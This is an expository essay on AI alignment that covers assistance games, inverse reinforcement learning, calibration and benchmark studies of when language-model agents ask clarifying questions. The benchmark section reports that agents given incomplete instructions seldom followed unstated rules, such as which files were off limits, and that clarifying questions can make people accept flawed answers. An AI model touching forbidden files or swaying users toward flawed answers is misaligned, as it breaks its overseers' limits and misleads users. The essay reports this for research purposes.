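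A machine that is uncertain about human objectives has a reason to leave things alone when it doesn't know what they are for. If people have already arranged something to suit themselves, a careless change is more likely to spoil it than improve it. Russell expects such a machine to be "minimally invasive". But this caution depends on treating the existing arrangement as evidence of what people want. A robot that thought Alice equally likely to want a vase whole or broken would average the two possibilities and might walk through it.

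The argument is weaker for things that people didn't arrange. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but didn't put there, so the algorithm wouldn't infer that they want it. A polluted river is poor evidence that anyone wants pollution, and a machine would first have to know how costly the river was to clean. The experiments avoided many such difficulties by giving the robot a complete account of how its world worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced that account with learned models and reproduced a specific skill in the physics simulator MuJoCo from a single observed state.

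### Calibration and timidity

A machine that avoids everything unfamiliar may just be overcautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a robot needs the right kind of uncertainty, so that it can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. One test is calibration, meaning that the machine's probabilities match how often it is right. If it is 95% sure that it has understood each of 100 requests, it should have understood about 95 of them.

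The example with actions A, B and C shows the harm miscalibration does. Suppose one machine acts as if the odds were even when its evidence gives objective 1 a 95% probability, and another makes the opposite mistake.

| Machine | If a question costs 1 | If a question costs 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | Asks and gets 9 instead of 9.2 | Asks and gets 4 instead of 9.2 |
| Overconfident | Takes A and gets 2 instead of 9 | Takes A and gets 2 instead of 4 |

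When asking a question has little downside, overconfidence does far more harm than underconfidence, which supports Russell's preference for machines that ask. When asking has a large downside, underconfidence does more harm. A machine that judged every action by its worst case would also do badly, because it would choose C for a value of 3 even when A had an average value of 9.2.

### Do language models ask?

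Language models face this choice whenever a request is ambiguous. Recent studies find that they often notice the ambiguity but usually guess. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. This partly reflects a readiness to call anything ambiguous, since many models also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous. When just given the questions to answer, no model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

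Newer models working as agents ask questions more often, but they vary widely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested each model in 100 office-work sessions with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent models with simulated users who made requests in their own words. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8% and the other seven in 5% or less.

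The software around a model also affects how often it asks for clarification. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with context and tools. Across vague or incomplete tasks, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5–10.7% in the other three.

Agents that rarely ask for clarification aren't necessarily making a mistake, because some ambiguities don't matter and some questions aren't worth asking. But the results suggest that agents also guess when the ambiguity matters. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 runs in which agents chose the right item on a website after an ambiguous request. In 69 of them, at least two items were still plausible and the agent happened to pick the right one, which a success rate alone would not show.

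Huang and colleagues found a problem similar to the lava problem. With complete instructions, agents finished the task and followed its rules in 76.5% of runs. When the instructions left out the rules, such as which files were off limits, agents still finished the task in 77.5% of runs but followed the missing rules in only 4.7%, and they never did both in the same run. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule it doesn't suspect exists. Huang and colleagues estimated that full answers to the questions agents did ask would have raised compliance to only 9.4%.

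Making agents ask more is only a partial remedy. On *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone assistants, the best agent obtained 44.3% of the information available only by asking. Adding a stage for questions raised this share and the success rate, but more of the questions were unnecessary. Li and colleagues found that 24% of 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already said. When they forced GPT-6 Astra to ask before acting, its average score on the users' requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their simulated users sometimes invented details in their answers, so real people might have helped the model more.

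Gulati and colleagues found that timing also matters when they supplied missing information at different points in a task. On one set of tasks, telling agents the goal after 10% of the work raised the success rate from 0.40 to 0.78, almost as high as with complete instructions from the start. Telling them after 70% of the work made no difference, presumably because they had already committed to the wrong goal. In the separate office-work sessions, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through.

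Agents can also ask too much. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) found that allowing a moderate number of questions raised success on airline and retail tasks from about 15% to over 21%, but further questions were counterproductive. Useless answers seem to have distracted these agents, though an ideal reasoner would ignore them. In a user study, *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that clarifying questions could also make people feel better understood and more willing to accept an answer that still had problems.

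Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent using the value of clarification. When given vague instructions, the agent asked 85.6% of the time. Across vague and clear instructions, its decision whether to ask was correct 83.95% of the time.

Giving a model more time to think doesn't have the same effect. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked fewer questions as they increased its reasoning effort, apparently because it spent the extra effort on composing an answer. Their program explicitly calculates the value of each question. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples from other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The program also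 outperformed an agent that always asked by about six percentage points, although the program looked only one question ahead.

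## The assistance game

In most of the examples so far, people revealed their preferences without trying to. Alice wrote a reward function or walked around a vase, and the robot drew conclusions from what she did. A person who knows that an assistant is watching can choose actions that are easy to interpret, and an assistant that expects this can learn more from each one. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), including Russell, modeled both sides of this exchange together mathematically in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is now better known as the assistance game.

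### Two players and one reward function

The players are a human and an assistant. The same reward function scores both of them, but only the human knows the reward parameter θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the game with two cooks. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and can't tell the assistant which. The game has eight elements:

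| Element | Meaning | In the cooking game |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world, which both players see | The ingredients prepared so far |
| A_H | The human's possible actions | Prepare one unit of bread, meat or tomatoes, or wait |
| A_R | The assistant's possible actions | The same |
| T | Probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | Each new unit joins the others on the counter |
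| Θ | The possible values of θ | Sandwich or soup |
| R | The reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | 1 for completing the right meal, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | Probabilities of the starting state and of θ | An empty counter, with each meal equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor | Below 1 if a quick meal is better than a slow one |

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from P₀. The human sees both, while the assistant sees only the state. Both players know P₀, so the assistant initially gives soup a probability of 50%, and the human knows this. In each round the players look at the state and choose their actions at the same time. Both then receive the reward, each sees what the other did, and T determines the next state.

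Suppose the human wants soup. In the first round, the assistant prepares meat, which both meals need, and the human prepares tomatoes, which only soup needs. The reward is 0 because no meal is finished, but the assistant is now 100% sure that the human wants soup. In the second round, one player adds bread and the other adds more tomatoes, and both get a reward of 1.

If she wants a sandwich, her best first move is to do nothing. Preparing bread wouldn't show which dish she wants, because soup needs bread too. If she waits, the assistant can infer that she doesn't want soup, since she would have prepared tomatoes if she did. Waiting would only lose time for a cook working alone, but it doesn't delay the meal here, because a sandwich takes three units and two cooks can still finish it in two rounds.

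The human's strategy specifies an action for every history of play and every θ, while the assistant's strategy can depend only on the history. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total reward, averaged over the possible values of θ. The human teaches and the assistant learns because doing so raises the reward they share, not because the rules require it.

### What earlier models left out

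Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that someone's behaviour appears to be optimising. The assistant watches passively and assumes that the human is acting as an expert who isn't trying to teach anyone. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

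In the cooking game, a human who ignored the assistant would pick at random among the ingredients her meal needs. If the assistant saw her prepare bread, its estimate of the chance that she wanted a sandwich would rise only from 50% to 60%, and it might well add the wrong ingredient next. In Malik and colleagues' simulations with three ingredients, the best pair of strategies for the assistance game always produced the right meal, while the IRL approach failed up to half the time.

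*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) came closer to the assistance game. Its assistant sees what a person does but not their goal, such as which computer folder they are looking for, and offers shortcuts. In the paper's model, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, a fixed rule gives the probability of each action the person might take, given the state and their goal. This has the advantage that the person doesn't have to be rational. However, the rule makes the person part of the environment, so their behaviour can't respond to what the assistant believes, and they would have no reason to send it a signal by waiting.

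Economists study a related difficulty, the principal–agent problem, in which a principal, such as an employer, must design incentives for an agent whose interests differ from the principal's. An assistance game has no such conflict, and the assistant goes wrong only because it doesn't know θ.

### Turning two players into one planner

Games in which two cooperating players have private information are hard to solve in general, because each player has to plan for everything the other might have seen. The time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. An assistance game is easier because the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start and which never changes.

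Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this fact to reduce the game to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent makes decisions step by step without seeing the whole state. Here the agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything the assistant sees. Each round, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and the human a rule, such as "tomatoes if you want soup, wait if you want a sandwich". The human applies the rule to the true θ, and the coordinator learns from the resulting action. The hidden state of this POMDP consists only of the world state and θ. A game with 100 world states and two possible meals therefore has 200 hidden states, however long it has been played.

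An agent in a POMDP can summarise all its past evidence as a probability for each hidden state. The assistant can see the world, so it only needs to remember its belief about θ. If two histories lead to the same counter and the same belief, the best way to continue is the same. But the assistant can form the right belief only if it knows which rule the human was following. Her waiting is conclusive evidence that she wants a sandwich if she follows the rule above, but it is no evidence if she would have waited in either case.

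The game is still hard because the coordinator has so many rules to choose from. With four possible actions and two meals, there are 4² = 16 rules for the human and 4 actions for the assistant, which makes 64 combinations each round. With six meals there are 4⁶ × 4 = 16,384.

Malik and colleagues avoided searching through the rules by using an algorithm that works backwards from the end of the game. At each step it already has the assistant's planned response to every human action, so it can calculate the human's best action for each θ directly and search only the assistant's actions. For a game with two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the solution time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four or more recipes the older method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. The algorithm also works when the human is only noisily rational.

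Even so, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) points out that solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, which puts it in a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general algorithm. Fern and colleagues proved that hidden-goal problems are just as hard, even when the result of every action is certain. They also found that when help never does harm and the person always accepts useful help, an assistant that looks only one step ahead does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. Larger assistance games need approximate methods such as AssistanceZero.

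### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a game with just two moves to show that an expert demonstration isn't always the best lesson. The human wants office supplies, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value of a paperclip. A staple is worth 1 − θ:

reward = θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples

The assistant starts by assigning equal probability to every value of θ. The human then makes either two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. Finally, the assistant makes either 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips, and the game ends.

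When the assistant moves, it has no further chance to learn, so it should act on its average estimate of θ. Making 90 staples is best if that average is below 4/9, making 90 paperclips is best if it is above 5/9, and making 50 of each is best in between.

A human who acts as an expert working alone makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. An assistant that expects this and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

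A human who foresees these responses can compare the total reward for each of her moves:

| Human makes | Assistant makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

One of each beats two staples when 92(1 − θ) is less than 51, which means θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. It beats two paperclips when 92θ is less than 51, which means θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. Between those values she should make one of each, although an expert working alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

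At θ = 0.49, for example, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so she gives up 0.02 at first by making one of each. But the assistant then makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. She gains 4.1 later and is 4.08 better off overall.

The assistant has no reason to change its responses when she starts doing this. One of each now means that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, and its average is still 0.5. Two staples now mean that θ averages about 0.22, so 90 staples is still the best reply.

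Averaged over all values of θ, her teaching raises the expected total only from 69 to about 69.27, because it changes her move only when θ is near the middle. But even an assistant that knew θ from the start would raise the total only to 69.28, so she can convey nearly everything about θ that is useful to the assistant with only three possible signals.

If an assistant assumes it is watching an expert, the human therefore has a reason to stop behaving like one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to do this. The assumption may work for new users but fail as they learn how the assistant responds.

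### Teaching on a grid

The paperclip game is small enough to solve by hand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a larger problem, a grid on which some areas were worth more than others. In the first half of the game a simulated human steered a robot around the grid while the assistant watched. In the second half the assistant steered the robot from a random starting square, using what it had learned.

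The researchers compared two ways for the human to demonstrate. The expert went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the assistant learned where the best square was but little else. The teacher also tried to help the assistant estimate the whole reward function accurately. In the paper's example, the teacher visited both areas of high reward, which helps an assistant that may start near either one.

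They ran both policies on the same 500 randomly chosen reward settings, with either 3 or 10 features determining the reward. The main measure was regret, the reward the assistant lost by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. Teaching led to significantly lower regret and brought the assistant's estimate closer to the truth on two other measures, even though the assistant used an ordinary IRL algorithm that didn't account for the teaching.

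Regret also depended on how rational the assistant expected the human to be, and was lowest between the extremes. An assistant that expected random behaviour learned nothing from her route, while for one that expected perfection, many values of θ predicted the same route, so she could not show it which was correct. The teacher was an algorithm that knew how the assistant learned, so the results show what good teaching can achieve rather than how well people teach.

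### An assistant that expects to be taught

Fisac and colleagues drew on research into how people teach each other. They call a human pedagogic if she considers what her actions will convey, and an assistant pragmatic if it interprets her actions assuming that she does. In their cooking simulation, with four recipes and a fairly reliable human (β = 5), a pedagogic human and a pragmatic assistant made the right meal 97% of the time. When the human acted as if alone and the assistant used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), they succeeded only 46% of the time. With a very erratic human (β = 1), the success rates were 29% and 24%, because the randomness in her actions obscured what they were meant to convey.

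Part of the difference comes from a limit on what IRL can infer. *One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, proves that this limit remains no matter how rational the human is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) demonstrates the limit with a human and an assistant who take turns building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The finished shape can be low, with two more blocks at the side, or tall, with one more at the side and one on top. The human places the third block, and the assistant places the last.

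A human working alone who wants the low shape has to place her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, she can place it at the side or on top, and she does each half the time. Suppose the assistant's initial belief in the low shape is b, and it sees her place a block at the side. By Bayes' rule, its new belief is

b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is a ceiling because it assumes she never makes a mistake. If b is 0.2, the new belief is only 1/3, so the assistant still thinks the tall shape is more likely and puts the last block on top. If she had started with a block on top, the assistant would have been sure she wanted the tall shape and would have put the last block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, a human who wants the low shape has no move that gets it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this assistant incorrigible because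 she can't correct its mistake.

One round of mutual reasoning removes the ceiling. Suppose the human imagines a naive assistant that uses the formula above and chooses its own moves noisily, with β = 1. Each correctly placed block earns 1 and each misplaced one loses 1. Starting from b = 0.2, her expected rewards for the last two blocks are:

| Human's goal | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
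| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

If she wants the tall shape, she is no longer indifferent, because a block on top makes the naive assistant surer of her goal and so more likely to finish the shape correctly. She therefore places a block on top for the tall shape and at the side for the low one. A pragmatic assistant that follows this reasoning can treat a block at the side as a clear sign of the low shape, whatever it believed before.

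Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that a single round of this reasoning solves the entire game under two conditions. First, the human's best actions for one goal must not overlap with her best actions for any other. Second, the pair must be able to do as well after the signal as if the assistant had known the goal from the start. The blocks meet both conditions. The paperclip game meets neither, because a single move has to signal a whole range of θ and because the human gives up some immediate reward to signal. When the conditions hold, an algorithm can find the solution about as quickly as if the assistant knew the goal.

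Complete certainty also requires a perfectly rational human. If the human's β is 5, the pragmatic assistant's belief in the low shape rises from 20% to about 71% under the same equations, well above the ceiling of 33%. If β is 1, the belief reaches only about 31%, which is below that ceiling, so the assistant gains nothing by expecting a signal.

### When people aren't teaching

A pragmatic assistant can also read too much into what people do. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a person who walks on the pavement beside a lawn. Someone trying to show that the grass is safe would walk on it, so a pragmatic assistant concludes that the grass is off limits. But a person who isn't trying to teach anything may just happen to take the pavement.

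Milli and Dragan proved that it is safer to assume that people aren't teaching. They compared a literal assistant, which assumes that the human acts as if alone, with a pragmatic one. The proof has three steps:

1. If the human teaches, the pragmatic assistant does at least as well as the literal one, because its strategy is the best response to teaching.
2. With a literal assistant, a human who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't, because the point of teaching is to improve the result.
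3. If the human doesn't teach, the literal assistant does at least as well as the pragmatic one, because its strategy is the best response to someone acting alone.

It follows that a literal assistant with a human who teaches never does worse than a pragmatic assistant with a human who doesn't. The block game shows the pattern. If 20% of people want the low shape and the assistant always makes its best move, the average rewards are:

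| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Human acts as if alone | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Human teaches | 1.6 | 2 |

The pragmatic assistant gains 0.4 when a person teaches and loses 0.4 when they don't, so it is the better choice only if more than half of people teach.

Milli and Dragan then examined demonstrations from 60 people, collected in an earlier experiment. Participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or dangerous, and the assistant had to infer which were safe. Some participants knew that a learner would see their route and that the learner's points would add to their own bonus. The pragmatic assistant did badly with people who weren't teaching, as the theory predicts. But even with people who were trying to teach, it was slightly less accurate than the literal assistant, though the difference could have been due to chance.

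One reason is that not everyone taught as the model predicted. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. In simulations, this mixture cut the pragmatic assistant's accuracy to 90%, still higher than the literal assistant's, so real people must have differed from the model in other ways too. When Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic assistant a model that predicted people's actions more accurately, its guesses about the tiles didn't improve. They suggest building assistants that are easier for people to teach.

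Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. The block game supports this. With the literal assistant, people who want the low shape can never get it. With the pragmatic assistant, each person has a move that produces the shape they want. People who want the tall shape fail to get it only if they start at the side, and they can learn not to.

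The reply doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan's proof, which compares total reward, not control. Which matters more depends on whether people will learn the signals. Someone who uses an assistant once may be better off with a literal one, while someone who works with one every day has time to learn what each action means. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac didn't test this with people. In a small pilot study, Malik and colleagues found some evidence that people teach a robot they are working with, but they describe the evidence as very preliminary.

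### Agreeing on what actions mean

The best pair of strategies is useful only if both players follow it. The coordinator in the POMDP gives instructions to the human as well as the assistant, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program people this way. They leave open how two independent players might arrive at matching strategies.

More than one pair of strategies can be stable. Fisac and colleagues imagine a human who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. If both players expect the red button to mean the blue object, neither has a reason to change, even though matching the colors seems more natural.

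The paperclip game also works with a reversed code, in which two paperclips mean "make staples". If θ is 0.2, a human who uses this code gets 0.4 from her paperclips and 72 from the assistant's staples. The total of 72.4 is slightly below the 73.6 she would get with the usual code. But if she uses the usual code and the assistant expects the reversed one, it makes 90 paperclips and the total falls to 19.6.

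People often settle on the most obvious convention, which economists call a focal point. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac rely on this when they start from how a human would act alone. A block at the side is already slight evidence for the low shape, and it becomes stronger evidence when the human and robot reason about each other.

Players might instead learn a convention through practice. *General cooperative inverse RL convergence*, a short technical note on the forum LessWrong, presents a proof that they can reach an equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The proof relies on a strong assumption that the human can teach the assistant, and the equilibrium may be inefficient, like the reversed code.

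*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), again co-authored by Russell, gives a stronger result for players who meet many times. In each round, the human sees θ and acts. The assistant sees the action, responds, and then sees the reward. Because θ can change every round, the players mainly have to learn what each action should mean.

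The benchmark is the best fixed pair of strategies anyone could have chosen with hindsight. The algorithms guarantee an average reward that approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that benchmark. If the best pair would have averaged 0.9 per round, the guarantee approaches about 0.57. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from the 63% level grows no faster than about T^(3/4). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds is at most about 0.1 per round.

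The human's algorithm plans for both players using the preferences seen so far, plays the human's part of the plan, and rarely changes the plan. The assistant's algorithm keeps a separate record for each human action and learns which response to it has recently earned the most, without needing a model of how the human thinks. If the players agree beforehand on a code for communicating new strategies, the total shortfall after T rounds grows as about T^(1/2), which is roughly 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds. No algorithm can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

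The 63% figure arises because the human has a limited number of signals. The players must choose which of the assistant's responses the signals will trigger, so that those responses together suit as many preferences as possible. This task includes the well-known hard problem of choosing a fixed number of sets to cover as many items as possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

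These guarantees apply only if the human follows the algorithm too, which real people are unlikely to do. They also require the assistant to see the reward after every round, which assumes that people reliably rate everything it does. Each round consists of one action and one response, so the results don't cover long tasks.

The sequence of preferences must also be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no such guarantee is possible if an adversary can choose each preference after studying the earlier rounds. In one game there are three possible preferences, the human has two signals, and the players score 1 when the assistant guesses the preference correctly. With hindsight, a fixed code that used one signal for each of the two most common preferences would have been right in at least two-thirds of the rounds. The adversary can hold the players to an average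 of one-half, which is at least one-sixth per round worse, however long they play. Even without an adversary, the guarantee no longer applies if the assistant's own actions change what a person wants, as Russell fears recommender systems do.

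## Inferring preferences from behaviour

In an assistance game, the assistant learns what the human wants by watching what she does. To do this, it needs some idea of how people's preferences lead to their actions. Russell's third principle, that behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences, depends on that idea being roughly right.

### Behaviour in the broad sense

Because Russell counts inaction, commands, artefacts and institutions as behaviour, a machine can learn from much more than the actions it sees. A wheelchair ramp is evidence that somebody wanted wheelchair users to be able to enter the building, even if the machine never saw anyone build it. The ramp is evidence because building it took effort, as did keeping the vase in Alice's room intact. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* points out that a dusty vase would reveal very little, because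 dust settles whatever Alice wants.

Inaction is harder to interpret. A man who pays for a gym membership and never goes may dislike exercise, or he may want to exercise but keep putting it off. A machine inferring his preferences has to decide whether his mistake was buying the membership or not using it.

### Running reinforcement learning backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Russell (1998) set out the idea in a short paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), Russell had already noticed that the problem has no unique answer, even with perfect information about someone's optimal behaviour.

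Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions that fit a given pattern of optimal behaviour. The set always includes the function that gives zero for everything, because it makes all actions equally good. To choose among the rest, they favoured reward functions under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule of thumb is convenient, but people's real preferences may be much weaker.

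Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, and neither does adding a bonus that the person later has to give back. Suppose a commuter's discount factor is 0.9 per step and a bridge takes one step to cross. A reward function might add 4.5 points for stepping onto the bridge and subtract 5 for stepping off. When she steps on, the later loss counts as 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the two cancel. A machine that wrongly included both the bonus and the penalty would still give her the right directions.

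Other ambiguities matter because they affect what the machine should do. If the commuter always takes the train, which is cheaper and cleaner than driving, her choice doesn't reveal whether she cares about money or the environment, and a machine booking her holiday would need to know. It could find out by watching what she does when the two considerations conflict, for instance when a fall in petrol prices makes driving cheaper than the train. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) studied a machine that acts for a person in a series of tasks, gets a demonstration each time its choice surprises them, and tries to keep the number of surprises low.

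### A rule for imperfect choosers

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Later researchers mostly assume that people are noisily rational, like Alice when she wrote a reward function for her robot. The general rule is:

probability of choosing an option = exp(β × value of that option) / sum over all options of exp(β × value)

A higher β means that the person chooses more reliably. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) combined observed actions with prior knowledge to assign a probability to each possible reward function, instead of selecting a single one.

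Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that a guest values tea 1 unit more than coffee or coffee 1 unit more than tea. The guest chooses tea. A guest who prefers tea would do this with probability e^β/(e^β + 1), and one who prefers coffee with probability 1/(e^β + 1). These add up to 1 and the prior odds are even, so by Bayes' rule the assistant's new probability that the guest prefers tea is also e^β/(e^β + 1).

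| β | Belief after one choice of tea | Belief after five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.99 | Almost 1 |

Each choice multiplies the odds by e^β, so five choices by a guest with a β of 1 are as informative as one choice by a guest with a β of 5. When β is 0, the guest chooses at random, so the assistant learns nothing from the choices.

A little randomness in a guest's choices can even help the assistant. A perfectly rational guest who prefers tea always drinks tea, whether the preference is strong or slight. A guest with a β of 1 drinks tea 73% of the time if tea is worth 1 more than the alternative and 88% of the time if it is worth 2 more, so the assistant can infer how strong the preference is from how often the guest chooses tea.

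But this works only if the assistant knows β. The formula contains only the product of β and value, so a careful guest who slightly prefers tea can behave exactly like a careless one who strongly prefers it. The formula also allows a negative β. A guest with a β of −1 who prefers coffee by 1 unit will choose tea 73% of the time, as often as a guest with a β of 1 who prefers tea by 1 unit.

### Signals as choices

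The same rule can handle corrections, instructions and praise. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each of these as a choice from a set of options, which the robot often has to guess. The robot also needs a way to translate each option into something it can evaluate, usually a course of action. For a robot moving around a room, this gives:

| What the person does | What the person could have done instead | What the robot compares |
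|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two routes | Picked the other | The two routes |
| Demonstrates a route | Demonstrated any other route | That route and all the others |
| Pushes the robot aside | Pushed it differently | The routes that would follow from each push |
| Gives an instruction | Given a different instruction | The routes that fit each instruction |
| Scolds the robot | Praised it | What the robot did and what the person expected |

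Considering what else a person could have said helps a robot avoid silly interpretations of an instruction. For example, a robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

A robot can also combine different signals. Suppose it starts with even odds that its owner wants it to stay off a rug. The owner quickly picks a route around the rug on a screen (β = 0.5), then pushes the robot away from the rug (β = 2). If each action is a choice between two options that differ in value by 1, the odds become e^0.5 × e², or about 12 to 1, and the robot is 92% sure. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative signals at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for working out the details.

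### The chess player who loses

People make mistakes, and a machine may take a mistake for a preference. In *If We Succeed*, Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational might conclude that she wanted to lose.

Noisy rationality deals well with a player's mistakes if they are random, because her dozens of good moves outweigh one bad one. But if she repeats a mistake, more evidence makes the machine more confident of the wrong answer. Suppose she falls for the same trap in ten games, and the machine assumes a β of 1 and a difference in value of 1 between the two moves. The odds it gives that she likes being trapped then grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

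A machine that tries to learn a person's weaknesses along with her preferences can't separate the two from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning, biases and errors. The machine sees only the behaviour. Their result holds even if the machine can predict what the person would do in every situation.

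Any reward function is consistent with a chess player's moves, because some planner would turn it into those moves. For example, a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce them. Inferring what she wants is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name the first. Without further assumptions, a machine can't limit the damage either, because whatever it does, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose.

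Scientists usually deal with competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the chess player |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wanted to make every move she made, including the blunders |
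| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hated every move and chose it for that reason |
| Indifferent: ignores rewards | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and just makes these moves |

The absurd explanations are short. Any correct explanation has to reproduce the player's moves, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. Suppose that program takes 1,000,000 bits. Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines to it, perhaps 100 bits. A sensible explanation, in which she wants to win but overlooks things, also has to specify which moves were mistakes and how serious they were. If its total length were 1,000,200 bits, a prior that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit would make each absurd explanation 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the sensible one.

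Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the absurd explanations are close to the minimum length in any reasonable programming language. They only conjecture that the sensible one is longer, on the plausible grounds that a full account of human bias would need a great deal of detail. For example, it would have to include that an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay for something, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

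Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity gives a machine no good reason to think the chess player wants to win. If both parts of the sensible explanation are reversed, she wants to lose and is as bad at losing as she previously seemed good at winning. The moves are the same, and the program is only slightly longer or shorter.

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a poker hand in which Alice holds a full house. Only an unlikely hand could beat it, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Someone who could read the program in her head might be able to tell which, but only after working out what its parts meant. In real life we would watch how Alice behaves in other hands and interpret that behaviour using assumptions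 we already hold about people.

People understand each other's motives fairly well, so the task is possible despite the theorem. They must rely on shared assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and a machine would need them too.

### Building in some psychology

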